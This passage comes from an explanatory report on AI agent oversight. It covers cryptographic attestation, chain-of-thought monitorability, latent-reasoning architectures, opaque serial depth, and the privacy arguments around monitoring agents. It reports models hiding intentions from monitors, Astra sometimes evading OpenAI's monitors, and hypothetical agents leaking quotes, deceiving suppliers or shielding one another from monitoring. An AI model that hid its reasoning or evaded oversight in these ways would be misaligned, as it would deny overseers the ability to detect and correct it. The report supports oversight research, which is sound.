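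Honest trading partners could close part of the gap without inspecting any data centre. A supplier could refuse to negotiate with an agent without a valid report, just as it could refuse unsigned orders. The manufacturer's hidden agent could then negotiate only if it forged a report or found a supplier that wanted the secret.

### Proofs and encrypted computation

Zero-knowledge proofs are one of two cryptographic ways to avoid trusting the chip. They let one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. An AI company could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its model and attach to each answer a proof that the fingerprinted model produced it. The same method could prove that a particular monitor read the conversation and returned "no alert".

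Such proofs are possible partly because checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Most of a model's computation consists of multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices. Suppose a company claims that A × B = C. Instead of repeating the multiplication, a checker can choose a random list of numbers r and compare A × (B × r) with C × r. For matrices with n rows and n columns, this takes roughly n² steps, compared with n³ for the usual multiplication method. A wrong C is very unlikely to pass if the checker chooses r from a large enough range. Zero-knowledge proofs add cryptography so that the checker doesn't have to see A, B or C.

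Checking the proof can take little computation, but producing it takes a lot. Gloria Z puts the slowdown at several orders of magnitude. Even a thousandfold slowdown would stretch a two-second response to 33 minutes. An agent that took 200 such steps would need more than four and a half days instead of about seven minutes. A company might therefore prove only a random sample of the steps, after the agent had finished.

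A zero-knowledge proof also hides the conversation only from whoever checks the proof. The company that runs the model still sees the text, because it needs the text to do the calculation. Each proof covers one calculation, so, as with attestation, a valid proof about one agent doesn't show that there are no other agents.

Homomorphic encryption hides the text from whoever runs the model. It lets a computer calculate on encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted result that only the holder of the key can read. By itself, it doesn't prove which model the computer used. A monitor's alert would also be encrypted, normally under the customer's key. This would help a manufacturer looking for a thief who had stolen its access codes, but a manufacturer that was itself the culprit could leave the alert unopened. Pattern Labs and Anthropic wrote in June 2025 that the technique was not yet mature enough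 for the scale and speed that AI models need.

Trusted hardware is much faster than either method and is already used in commercial products. Its guarantees depend on trustworthy chipmakers, physical security and correct software, whereas a zero-knowledge proof depends mainly on mathematics and on a correct description of the calculation. Only trusted hardware is practical today for an agent that has to answer a supplier within seconds.

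### Audits of secret models with secret tests

The same hardware could let an outside auditor test an AI company's model without the company revealing its weights or the auditor revealing its questions. The sealed machine would load both, run the test, and release only the score and a signed report of the software that produced it. This might have addressed the ARC Prize Foundation's objection to exposing its private questions when testing Fable 5.

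Experiments so far are small. Gloria Z describes research in which a small model ran inside a processor's protected area and the verification methods looked promising, but researchers have yet to try them on frontier models or in production. Size matters because a small model fits inside one main processor, while a frontier model must run across many AI chips, each with its own protection and report.

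An audit needs only one sealed machine, so undeclared computing is less of a problem than it is for monitoring. The difficulty is showing that customers later use the same model that was audited. The audit report could include a hash of the model's weights, which customers would compare with the hash in their own sessions. Gloria Z warns that this check could fail if the hash is computed carelessly. Companies often store weights less precisely to save memory. If they compute the hash before that step, or don't fix the order of the weights, two models that behave very differently could share the same hash.

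## The case for keeping reasoning and messages in readable language

A sealed monitor with access to everything two agents exchange is of little use if the agents no longer communicate in words. Some researchers therefore want AI developers to build only models that reason and send messages in language people can read. On this view, oversight depends on design decisions that a company makes long before anyone argues over who may read a model's messages.

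*Chain of Thought Monitorability* set out this position in July 2025. Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and elsewhere wrote it together, so competitors publicly agreed on the value of readable reasoning, which they might lose. Its main argument is that a model can answer an easy question without writing out its reasoning, but a hard problem takes more consecutive steps than the model can perform before it has to write a word. So if the purchasing agent needed a long, intricate plan to deceive the supplier, much of that plan should appear in its notes.

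### What developers have promised

In January, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, recommended in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that until researchers can learn as much from a model's internal states as from its written reasoning, developers should prefer designs that need written reasoning for long chains of steps. It also wanted developers to publish monitorability scores and consider them when designing models. For instance, a company might reject a change that made a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read.

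The Forum also advised against training a chain of thought to "look nice". If developers penalise a model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to leave them out and act on them anyway. OpenAI has tried to follow such a rule since its first reasoning model. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) explains that the company rewards the results of the reasoning but tries not to supervise the reasoning itself, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything there. He says OpenAI hid the raw chain of thought from users mainly to avoid pressure to tidy it up, and only secondarily to stop rivals from copying it.

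These promises are weaker than they may sound. In September, news broke that OpenAI's Astra model repeated some of its layers. Kahn reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if this was true, the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". But the Forum's recommendation applies only "all else equal", and the brief says other considerations may override it. A large enough cost saving could be one of those considerations.

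### How a model can skip the writing

An ordinary model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers and passes it up through perhaps 60 layers. Each layer can also use numbers stored from earlier words, but only those from the same layer. Information therefore moves only to later words and higher layers. At the top, the model picks a word, and nothing else goes back to the bottom layer, so a chain of steps too long for 60 layers has to pass through text.

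Coconut, a method from Meta in 2024, removes that requirement. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) describes how it feeds the model's hidden state, a vector from near the last layer, directly back into the first layer. The model can do this many times before it answers. Where a written chain would contain "1200", a Coconut model passes on a vector. Training adjusts all these steps together, so each vector comes to hold whatever helps the next step, whether or not a person could understand it. Some related methods feed back a blend of several words, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. An agent choosing between offers of $4.00 and $4.05 could then carry both options forward.

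Looping, or recurrent depth, adds computation before each word instead. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that runs one block of layers repeatedly, with a number of repetitions that can change after training. The method needs no special training data, and the researchers argue that it can capture kinds of reasoning that are hard to put into words. The model still has to produce a word after each set of loops, which limits how long it can go without writing. The paper also proposes a variant whose loops share stored numbers. According to Sheffield and colleagues, this removes the limit, because the last loop on one word can feed the first loop on the next, so the hidden chain grows with every word.

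Agents can extend a chain of unwritten reasoning by passing activations to one another. If ten agents work in sequence and each passes its hidden state to the next, the chain can run through all ten. An agent could also store activations as a memory and read them back a month later. Today's agents can keep such memories as text, which an overseer can read.

### What fits in a word and in a vector

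Choosing one word from a vocabulary of 128,000 conveys at most about 17 bits (log₂ 128,000). A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each can hold up to 65,536 bits, nearly 3,900 times as much. This difference helps explain why engineers find vectors attractive and overseers worry about them.

Capacity is only an upper limit, though, and agents may use far less of it. Suppose the purchasing agent has read 10,000 words of correspondence and hands its cache to a second copy of the same model. If the cache holds two vectors of 4,096 numbers for each word at each of 60 layers, it fills about 79 billion bits, while the correspondence holds at most 170,000. Yet running the same model on the correspondence again would reproduce the whole cache, apart from rounding errors. An auditor with the model and the correspondence could therefore recompute the cache and check that the agent had passed on nothing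 else. The auditor still wouldn't know what the model had concluded from the correspondence, which a written message would have stated.

### Measuring the longest unwritten stretch

An overseer learns more from how long a model can work without writing than from how much fits in a vector. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes a way to measure this length. It treats a model's whole run as a network of elementary operations and marks every point where the run passes through something people can interpret, such as a written word. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path between such points.

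Sheffield and colleagues, at the safety research organisation Redwood Research, made the definition more precise. They count a point as readable if the model first learned to produce human material there, such as text or code. Its developers must not have added symbols without a human meaning, or trained the model to use words as a code for other kinds of data. The definition doesn't require the text to be clear in practice. That is a weakness, but it lets a company work out the depth before it pays for training.

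For an ordinary model they give an approximate formula:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

L is the number of layers, d the length of each vector and S the length of the text, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. The logarithms appear because most of the work is adding up long lists of numbers. A computer can add the numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, so a list of 4,096 numbers takes 12 rounds. With 60 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and a text of 131,072 words or pieces of words, the depth is 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920.

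| Design, built from the same 60 layers | Calculation | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model that writes 1,000 words of reasoning | 1 × 4,920 | 4,920 |
| Looped model that runs all its layers four times per word | 4 × 4,920 | 19,680 |
| Coconut-style model that takes 1,000 hidden steps | 1,000 × 4,920 | 4,920,000 |

Writing more doesn't increase the ordinary model's depth, because the count restarts with each word. Sheffield and colleagues found no open-weight model with written reasoning whose depth exceeded 17,000. Four loops would take even this mid-sized example past that depth, but two would make it only as deep as an ordinary model with 120 layers.

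A model's calculated depth can depend heavily on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google DeepMind model, refines a draft of many words over several rounds and carries extra numbers from one round to the next. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, calculated that with 48 rounds it is 28.6 times as deep as the comparable ordinary model if its intermediate states are unreadable, but only 1.1 times as deep if people can interpret them. Sheffield and colleagues count these states as unreadable because nothing in the training ties the extra numbers to human language.

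People may also find a low depth figure too reassuring. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a forum post from September 2026, quotes the researcher Geoffrey Irving, who asked specialists in the theory of computation about this. They told him that limiting depth achieves little unless the limit is very low. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) also warns that agents could communicate a great deal out of sight by sharing parts of their caches, while adding hardly any depth.

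### What latent designs offer

Reasoning in text uses a lot of compute. The model runs all its layers for every word, including words that only make the sentence grammatical, and a second agent then has to process the text from the beginning. Rossi and colleagues' adapter avoids that last step by letting agents exchange caches instead.

Estimates of the savings from looping vary widely. Kahn cites unnamed studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90 percent less computing power. A commenter on the forum post about Astra cites a smaller gain, from a paper in which running a block twice made a model perform as if it had 1.38 times as many parameters. At that rate, a model with 7.25 trillion parameters could perform as well as one with 10 trillion. This would save more memory than computation, because the second pass takes as much computation as the first. Another commenter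 says one recent looped model is about 30 percent faster. Even the smaller savings would matter to a company with a very large computing bill.

Latent reasoning can be less accurate than written reasoning. The small latent-reasoning models that Ferreira and colleagues tested did somewhat worse at school mathematics than the model that wrote out its reasoning, though this gap may not last.

Companies also have a commercial reason to use hidden reasoning, since rivals can't train their own models on text that was never written. A developer that keeps everything readable gives up this protection as well as the savings. IAPS's *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* calls the overall disadvantage to the developer the "monitorability tax" and describes a coordination problem in which every company might prefer readable models but none wants to be the only one to accept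 that disadvantage.

### Models already in use

No public evidence shows that any frontier model in use feeds its hidden states back the way Coconut does. Astra seems to be the nearest case. Pachocki stated that the depth of OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", and the forum post guesses from this that Astra runs three or four loops. Moonshot's Kimi K3 instead carries a running numerical summary from word to word. Sheffield and colleagues consider the resulting increase in depth moderate but somewhat concerning.

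Ryan Greenblatt, one of Sheffield's co-authors, objected that Pachocki's statement would still be true if Astra's depth were adjustable and OpenAI had set it low for now. To get a deeper ordinary model, a company has to train a new one at great expense, but it might make a looped model deeper with little or no extra training. However, the largest looped model in the published literature uses only two loops, according to an AI-written survey in the forum post, so more loops may not be worthwhile. Several experts Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

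Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, however, it received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra may behave better, but this is harder to confirm because the model is harder to monitor.

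Sheffield and colleagues think greater depth may have contributed to the decline. Pachocki blames other changes. Agents increasingly mix reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their reasoning and at solving problems without writing any. OpenAI's November study supports parts of both explanations. It found that some architectural changes improved unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text written by other models could make a model better at controlling its chain of thought. Banning latent architectures would therefore remove one cause of the decline but leave several others.

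The decline also goes beyond one company's product. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) at Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models before release, report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

### How much ordinary models leave unwritten

Critics of this position can point out that readable text guarantees little, because ordinary models already do some work that doesn't appear in it. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested this by making models answer immediately, with no reasoning. In some runs they inserted a meaningless sequence before the answer, such as a list of animals or the digits of pi. The sequence was the same for every question, so it couldn't contain hints. If scores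 rose anyway, the model had done useful work that no reader of the text could see.

In tests of 13 frontier models on multiplication, nested arithmetic and counting the variables in a piece of code, with 1,000 problems per task, filler raised accuracy by up to 13 percentage points. The effect was erratic. With Qwen3-235B, every kind of filler helped with counting variables, but none helped with nested arithmetic. In a further test, Claude Opus 4.5 used the filler to satisfy a hidden arithmetic condition without doing worse at its main task.

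It is still unclear how filler helps. In one multiplication test, it helped even when it had no access to the question, so the model can't have been using that space to work on the problem. Filler also lets a model do more computation in parallel but adds no layers, so it shouldn't be able to replace a long chain of steps in which each depends on the last. Scores with filler stayed below those with written reasoning, and Baherwani and colleagues don't claim that filler would defeat a monitor in a realistic case. Their results are strong evidence against the idea that the text shows all of a model's reasoning, but only weak evidence against the claim that models have to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems.

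That claim depends on how hard a problem has to be before a model must write out its reasoning, and the threshold is rising. In *Think Fast* (2026), Gould and colleagues estimated the length of task, in human working time, that models can complete without writing any reasoning. The forum post on Astra, whose author worked on that study, gives a rule of thumb that 1.3 times as many layers doubles this length, but says the exact number is uncertain. In *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability*, MBaert (2026) separately tested OpenAI's models. With reasoning switched off, the task length at which Astra succeeded half the time was about four times that of GPT-5.6 Sol and seven times that of GPT-4.

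By the rule of thumb, task length doubles each time the number of layers grows by a factor of 1.3, so doubling the layers would increase task length about sixfold. That makes the result less surprising than it is to MBaert, who concludes that depth must be a poor guide because Astra is supposedly less than twice as deep as GPT-4. The comparison is loose, because repeated layers probably help less than new ones and Astra differs from GPT-4 in many other ways. But if it is even roughly right, a model "within a factor of two" of GPT-4's depth could still do much more unseen.

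### Accurate reasoning and useful reasoning

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Faithfulness is separate from monitorability, and *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows that success on one doesn't establish the other.

In their first study, models analysed computer code for security flaws, and a jury of three AI models judged the analyses. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and the correct answer. It gave the right verdict on only 42 percent of one model's analyses, while calling every analysis correct would have scored 53 percent. Across analyses from three models, it recognised only 4 of the 34 incorrect ones. The jury failed even though everything it needed was readable, so no rule about architecture would fix this problem.

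The second study used questions with a hint attributed to an authority. A monitor correctly identified the cases where the hint had changed the answer, although Li and colleagues could not establish that the reasoning was faithful. A simple rule based only on the final answer did equally well, so the monitor's success is weaker evidence for reading the reasoning than it appears.

For an overseer, monitorability matters more than faithfulness. If the purchasing agent writes about using the $3.90 quote shortly before it leaks the figure, the note is a useful warning even if it misdescribes the agent's motives. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer chains of thought were typically easier to monitor. So readable reasoning can be worth keeping even if much of it is unfaithful, as long as models keep writing enough of it.

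### What a rule should forbid

People who want to protect readable reasoning disagree about whether to restrict how models are designed or require them to pass a test. The opening post of the forum discussion *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese ...* proposes a test ("neuralese" is a nickname for latent reasoning). A company could use a model internally only if its monitor caught the model when testers had it attempt sophisticated sabotage. The monitor could use any method the company uses in practice, including reading activations, so a model with latent reasoning would be acceptable if the company could really understand it.

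One reply is that this test comes too late, because by then the company has spent a fortune on training and its staff will be tempted to dispute the method or make a superficial fix. Such tests also cover only the kinds of misbehaviour that somebody thought of, and a new architecture might cause harm gradually, over several generations of models. The proposal's author answers that a design is easier to stop once there is evidence against it. Both arguments have force, and a company could combine the two rules by calculating depth before training, when changing the design is cheap, and testing the finished model for problems that a depth limit doesn't catch.

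Outsiders would need information to hold a company to either rule. Redwood Research wants companies to report the depth of all their near-frontier models, including internal prototypes, and to have independent inspectors verify the figures. Companies would also disclose whether agents share caches or keep memories as activations. The inspectors might not need to see the designs, because they could interview employees and give them a confidential way to report false statements.

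Developers may also be able to restore some lost monitorability. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its own output. It improved monitorability in all three test models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. The Forum generally advises against training the chain of thought, but this method does so without a monitor that the model could learn to fool. It needs a written chain of thought, so it can't help once a model has stopped writing one.

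Messages between agents may need a separate rule, because the people who run open-weight models can connect them in ways their developers never intended. The temptation to do this is probably greatest inside a single company, where many copies of one model work together and can exchange caches without an adapter. The manufacturer and the supplier are more likely to use different models and to want a record in case of a dispute. Their contract could require their agents to negotiate in plain language, though the agents may still develop a shorthand.

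## Which scanning arguments carry over to AI agents?

A contract that requires two agents to negotiate in plain language does not settle who may read their messages. Phone owners have a strong claim that outsiders should not read their messages without good reason. An agent's channel may deserve the same protection, depending on whose privacy a monitor would invade. The principal, other people whose information the agent handles, and possibly the agent itself might have an interest in privacy. Hardly anyone has applied the scanning arguments to agents directly, so most of the comparisons below are inferences from writing about phones, chatbots and connected machines.

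### Whose privacy is at stake

The principal's interest in privacy is the easiest to establish. Someone who asks an AI assistant about a divorce has the same reasons for privacy as someone who asks a friend. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that the US Stored Communications Act, which protects messages held by online services, covers both prompts and replies. Courts have treated a browser's exchanges with a website as electronic communications for more than 20 years.

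Companies also have secrets to protect. In 2017 the European Commission proposed a regulation that would have made messages between machines confidential and protected companies as well as individuals. It never became law, and its drafters had connected devices in mind. If applied to agents, it would have covered the bearings negotiation, but probably not an agent that works entirely inside the manufacturer, because it exempted networks open only to a company's own members.

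Third parties are in the weakest position because they often don't know that an agent is involved. Nabil Benamar, a professor at Moulay Ismail University, points out in CircleID's *AI Agents and the End of Endpoint Privacy* that a recipient's agent can read a message once it arrives, and the sender cannot tell. *Who are you?* (2026), a study of AI imitations of real people, gives a relative's address and a friend's sexual history as examples of what private conversations contain. The researchers removed third parties' names from their own system, but removing names can stop the system from recalling useful information.

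An agent's own claim to privacy is much more speculative. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) note in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* that earlier work on AI welfare lists surveillance, confinement and shutdown as things that would at first sight harm an AI system that has welfare. They also cite researchers who think that consciousness probably requires a living organism, or that language models lack the neural features associated with it. If those researchers are right, the agent has no interests that a monitor could harm. The evidence doesn't settle the matter, but according to MINT Lab's *AI Welfare*, some American states have already moved to ban legal personhood for AI.

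Even if agents did have interests, people could still be justified in monitoring them. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026), which takes that possibility seriously, holds that moral consideration is compatible with oversight, interruption and correction, and that a system's strong refusal to be deleted doesn't prove it has welfare. Cassel and colleagues worry that agents who come to believe monitoring is harmful might shield other agents from it. Nobody has shown that concern for other models leads current models to do this. For now, the case for protecting an agent's channel rests on the interests of the people behind the agent.

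### Four arguments that depend on people

Opponents of phone scanning objected that it searched people without any reason to suspect them, discouraged them from speaking freely, lacked their real consent and used their own devices against them. The table shows which of these objections apply to a personal assistant that reads its owner's messages, an agent on the manufacturer's own network that checks its invoices, and the two agents negotiating over bearings.

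| Objection | Personal assistant | Company's internal agent | Two companies' agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search without suspicion | Holds | Fails for the company's own checks, except where they expose staff | Holds against outsiders, but less strongly than for people |
| Chilled speech | Holds | Holds for staff who write prompts | Mostly fails |
| Lack of consent | Holds, especially for the owner's contacts | Holds for staff and customers | Fails for the companies if they agree; holds for people they discuss |
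| Ownership of the device | Holds on the owner's device; less clear in the cloud | Supports monitoring by the company | Protects each company's end from the other |

Abelson and colleagues called phone scanning "bulk intercept, albeit automated and distributed", because it would have searched everyone without a warrant. *When PETs misbehave* (2023) adds that even a scan that finds nothing gives the government information, because it implies the phone holds no illegal content. The owner of an AI assistant could make both complaints about a monitor that reports to the authorities.

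AI companies already search users' conversations before they suspect anyone. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo et al., 2026) examines cases where a company reports a conversation to the police without being asked. In September 2026 a woman in Florida told Claude that she would attack a sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic detected the messages and contacted the authorities, and police arrested her for making written threats. In June 2025 OpenAI suspended an account used for conversations about gun violence but did not tell the police. In February 2026 the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

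The Canadian case shows the harm that may follow when a company doesn't report a user, though nobody can know whether a report would have prevented the killings. But users have little idea what will get them reported. Cheon and colleagues read 27 public documents from six American AI companies and found no specific factual thresholds for reporting a user. None of the companies disclosed whether it would tell users afterwards that it had reported them.

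The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches, restricts only the government, so it does little to limit a company's own monitoring (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). It matters more when the police ask for the data. In June 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Chatrie v. United States* that police conduct a search when they obtain a phone user's location history from Google. The majority found that users don't give up constitutional protection by accepting an app's terms, according to UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026). Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*, caution that a ruling about location doesn't by itself protect chat logs. They think the ruling's reasoning, together with an appeals court's 2010 ruling on email, makes a strong argument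 that police need a warrant for chat logs.

The objection to searching without suspicion is much weaker when a company checks its own agents. The manufacturer can check its invoice agent's work without suspecting a problem, just as it can audit its own accounts. An outsider who reads the bearings negotiation is searching two companies, but inspectors already visit food factories and examine banks without suspecting them. Although routine checks on companies' agents could expose trade secrets, they are less objectionable than routine checks on everyone's phone.

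People may keep quiet if they fear being overheard. EFF, an American digital-rights group, gives the examples of someone asking a chatbot how to protect themselves at a protest or escape an abusive relationship. Keeping quiet is a greater disadvantage with an agent than with a web browser because, as *PromptPET* (2026) observes, an agent performs better the more its user reveals. An employee might likewise avoid asking the company's agent how to report a manager. This concern doesn't apply to the bearings agents. They may behave differently when monitored, which makes the record a poorer guide to their unmonitored behavior, but nobody loses any freedom of speech. If monitoring discourages their principals from fixing prices, that is a benefit.

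Consent is a bigger problem for agents than for ordinary apps. An assistant's owner can agree to a monitor, although *AI Assistants*, by de Alfaro, Fábrega and colleagues, calls consent through terms of service "largely a farce" because users rarely read and understand the terms. The owner's friends can't agree to a monitor they don't know about. *Who are you?* recommends putting controls in the messaging platform, which could notify the other person, respect a refusal for one conversation and revoke an assistant's access later. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) warns that even then, another agent may keep acting as if the consent still held, and others may already have stored the data.

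Two companies can agree in their contract who may monitor a negotiation between their agents and why. But if the supplier's agent explains a late delivery by mentioning a warehouse worker's sick leave, the agreement wouldn't cover that worker.

Levy and Robinson accepted that people might legitimately object to a phone that could incriminate them for someone else's benefit. They thought this objection had to be weighed against the benefits to all users, and noted that software on people's devices already looked for suspicious activity. The objection applies unchanged to an assistant on its owner's laptop. A cloud assistant runs on the provider's computer, but that may not matter much. Suarez and Mieczkowski quote the *Chatrie* majority, which compared location history to emails and photographs that a user "reasonably views as his own", even on Google's servers.

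### What an operator can do with an agent but not with a person

A company can copy an AI agent, put the copy through a thousand fake negotiations and read its notes, which it can't do with an employee. The quotes can be invented, so no real rival's prices are exposed. If the purchasing agent never leaks the quote in 1,000 independent rehearsals, the manufacturer can be 95 percent confident that the leak rate under those conditions is below about 0.3 percent, because (1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. A rate of 0.3 percent would still mean about 30 leaks in 10,000 real negotiations. The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in rehearsals as in real negotiations, which the manufacturer can check only by doing some monitoring of the real ones.

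A fault in one copy of a model probably exists in other copies with similar instructions and tools, whereas searching one person's phone reveals little about anyone else's. An overseer could therefore read the records of a sample of agents, perhaps only at companies that volunteer, and the developer could retrain the model to correct the fault in every copy. This weakens the argument for reading everybody's conversations. Sampling doesn't help against a customer who gives criminal instructions to an agent that has no fault, because the sample may never include that customer.

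False alarms about agents can also do less damage. A person wrongly accused of a crime may face a police interview, whereas an agent can wait while someone checks the alert. But many alerts also put the principal under suspicion, and the principal deserves the same safeguards as any other suspect.

An operator can also refuse to run an agent without a monitor, since users have no general right to an unmonitored agent on someone else's computer. American law on private companies' use of data varies by industry and state, and employment and privacy laws may still limit what the operator does with people's information. If a government ordered every operator to monitor, the constitutional objections to searching without suspicion might apply again.

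### What agents' records reveal about people

An agent's record can contain much more about people than their own messages do. Suppose a friend proposes dinner and the owner's assistant answers, "Sorry, can't do Tuesday". Before answering, it may have opened the calendar, found a family court hearing and checked an email from a lawyer, and all of that could be in the record. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that agents may carry information between parts of life that people usually keep separate, such as home and work.

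Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured what someone could infer from an agent's tool calls alone in *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* They invented 1,000 people, each with 17 personal attributes, and had agents carry out travel, health, shopping and career-learning tasks for them with real tools. The agents made about 17 calls per task. Four AI models then tried to guess the attributes without seeing the conversations. In one illustration, the locations, travel times and means of transport an agent looks up hint at the user's health and religion.

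Given the records of one task, the models guessed 26.25 percent of the attributes correctly, compared with 17.97 percent without any records. Linking all four of a person's tasks raised this to 32.77 percent. The models rarely recovered highly specific identifiers, with only 35 correct guesses out of 16,000. The records leaked a modest amount of information. The experiment can't establish whether the records or people's own messages reveal more, because the people were synthetic and Duan and colleagues didn't compare the two.

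The details of each call revealed the most. The instructions sent to a tool improved the guesses by 13.18 percentage points over tool names and the order of calls alone, and the results it returned improved them by 10.01. An operator who wants to check actions without profiling people could therefore leave out many of these details. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) notes that a log can show that an agent sent a message without showing who authorised the recipient. Keeping everything wouldn't fix that and would expose workers and users to surveillance. The paper recommends limiting what the records are used for and who can see them, and extracting only the evidence a dispute requires.

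Authorities have begun to ask for such records, though rarely so far. TechSpot reports that OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier.

### Too much protection, or too little

AI agents have no embarrassment, friendships or political opinions for privacy to protect. If lawmakers still treated every agent's channel like a private letter, a company could send its most questionable decisions through agents and claim a privacy that its ordinary business correspondence doesn't have. Three suppliers could run thousands of copies of their agents at once and secretly coordinate more prices than any group of human conspirators could.

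Some companies may already be too cautious about monitoring. CPO Magazine's *Do AI Agents Have Rights?* recounts an overheard claim that a company couldn't monitor its developers' coding tools because of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, even when the developers used company systems and company-licensed AI. The article contrasts careful compliance with overcorrection out of fear. Developers' privacy rights at work are a reason to limit who reads their prompts, but hardly a reason to leave the agent's commands unrecorded.

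The European proposal of 2017 met a similar objection. KHL's *Industry bodies warn against ePrivacy* (2017) reports that makers of construction and farm equipment thought confidentiality rules for machine traffic could seriously harm their industries' move to digital technology. They had a commercial interest in lighter rules, but reading an excavator's fuel report does not seem to harm anyone's dignity.

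Too little protection could do more harm, because if agents have no privacy of their own, officials might conclude that they can freely inspect whatever agents handle, including their owners' mail. Even if the permanent European scanning law leaves out encrypted messages, a recipient's assistant may copy their text into an unencrypted transcript that the exclusion might not cover. Green's fear about who may question an assistant could then come true through a rule meant for software. A power to inspect agents' transcripts could give a government much of what it failed to get through phone scanning, and it would reach people who have never used an assistant.

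A better rule would depend on whose information the record contains. Hogan Lovells (2019), a law firm, argued that the European rules should cover only personal data, which would exclude machine data with no personal identifiers. This rule would be hard to apply because somebody has to read a record to find out what is in it. Duan and colleagues' models could also infer things about people whose identifiers they almost never recovered.

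Narrow permissions avoid much of this difficulty. If the purchasing agent can access catalogues and past orders but not staff email or personnel files, the manufacturer can monitor it closely while learning little about anyone's private life. A personal assistant would be nearly useless without access to its owner's private information, so outsiders should need at least as good a reason to read its transcript as to search the owner's phone.

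## Can a monitor's scope and errors be limited and checked from outside?

A search warrant normally states what officers may look for, but a monitor that reads agents' transcripts has no such limits unless somebody writes them. People outside the company that runs the monitor cannot easily tell whether it stays within those limits or how often it is wrong. Frequent errors also make it harder to notice that a monitor has secretly been set to flag something else, because the extra alerts look like ordinary mistakes.

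### Lists and judgements

Apple's abandoned photo scanner looked for copies of images on a list. The list's keepers can count its entries, fingerprint the whole list and compare two versions entry by entry. Perceptual hashing makes the scanner's scope slightly less exact, since it also matches altered copies and the occasional unrelated picture, but looking for a new kind of picture should require new entries.

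A monitor that looks for "dangerous behaviour" by agents is a classifier, a program that sorts things into categories. Its scope is every possible transcript it would flag, which nobody can list in full. Its instructions give some idea of that scope, but "signs of an attack on a computer system" might cover a thief, a company testing its own defences, and a journalist asking how a breach happened. Two models with the same instructions will draw the line in different places, and two versions of one model may too.

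An update can change what either kind of monitor looks for, by adding protest photographs to a list or a sentence about tax evasion to a classifier's instructions. Apple's matching software would have run on people's phones, so researchers could at least have examined updates to it. An AI provider's monitor runs on servers, so the provider can change it without sending anyone an update, and could use different instructions for different customers.

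Users may not notice when a monitor acts on them. Claude Fable 5 had a safeguard that switched people to a less capable model if they were using it to build advanced AI. The switch was not visible, so a researcher might have mistaken the weaker model's answer for Fable's. After researchers complained, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) in June that it would make the safeguard visible. Users would see flagged requests fall back to the older Opus 4.8, and software connected directly to the model would receive a reason.

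### A scanner with a hidden second purpose

Even with a perfect list, the matching software can have a second function. Jain, Creţu and colleagues (2023), in *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose*, built scanning models that detected copies of listed images but also recognised one chosen person. The altered models detected copies as well as ordinary models did, but flagged about 67 percent of new photographs of that person, compared with about 1 percent for ordinary models. On a large set of unrelated pictures, they raised about 2,770 false alarms per million, compared with 2,870 for ordinary models, so the total would not have raised suspicion.

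An auditor with photographs of the chosen person could easily have found the second purpose, but would have needed to know whom to look for. Jain and colleagues don't claim that it was undetectable. They also assumed that the software's supplier could see the flagged pictures. Apple's reviewers would have ignored an innocent portrait, but a law could require companies to send flagged pictures straight to a public authority.

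Agent monitors seem at least as vulnerable to this, because a language model can already recognise mentions of a politician, a trade union or a rival company. An auditor could test a thousand suspicious topics without testing the one that mattered.

### Proving what is on a secret list

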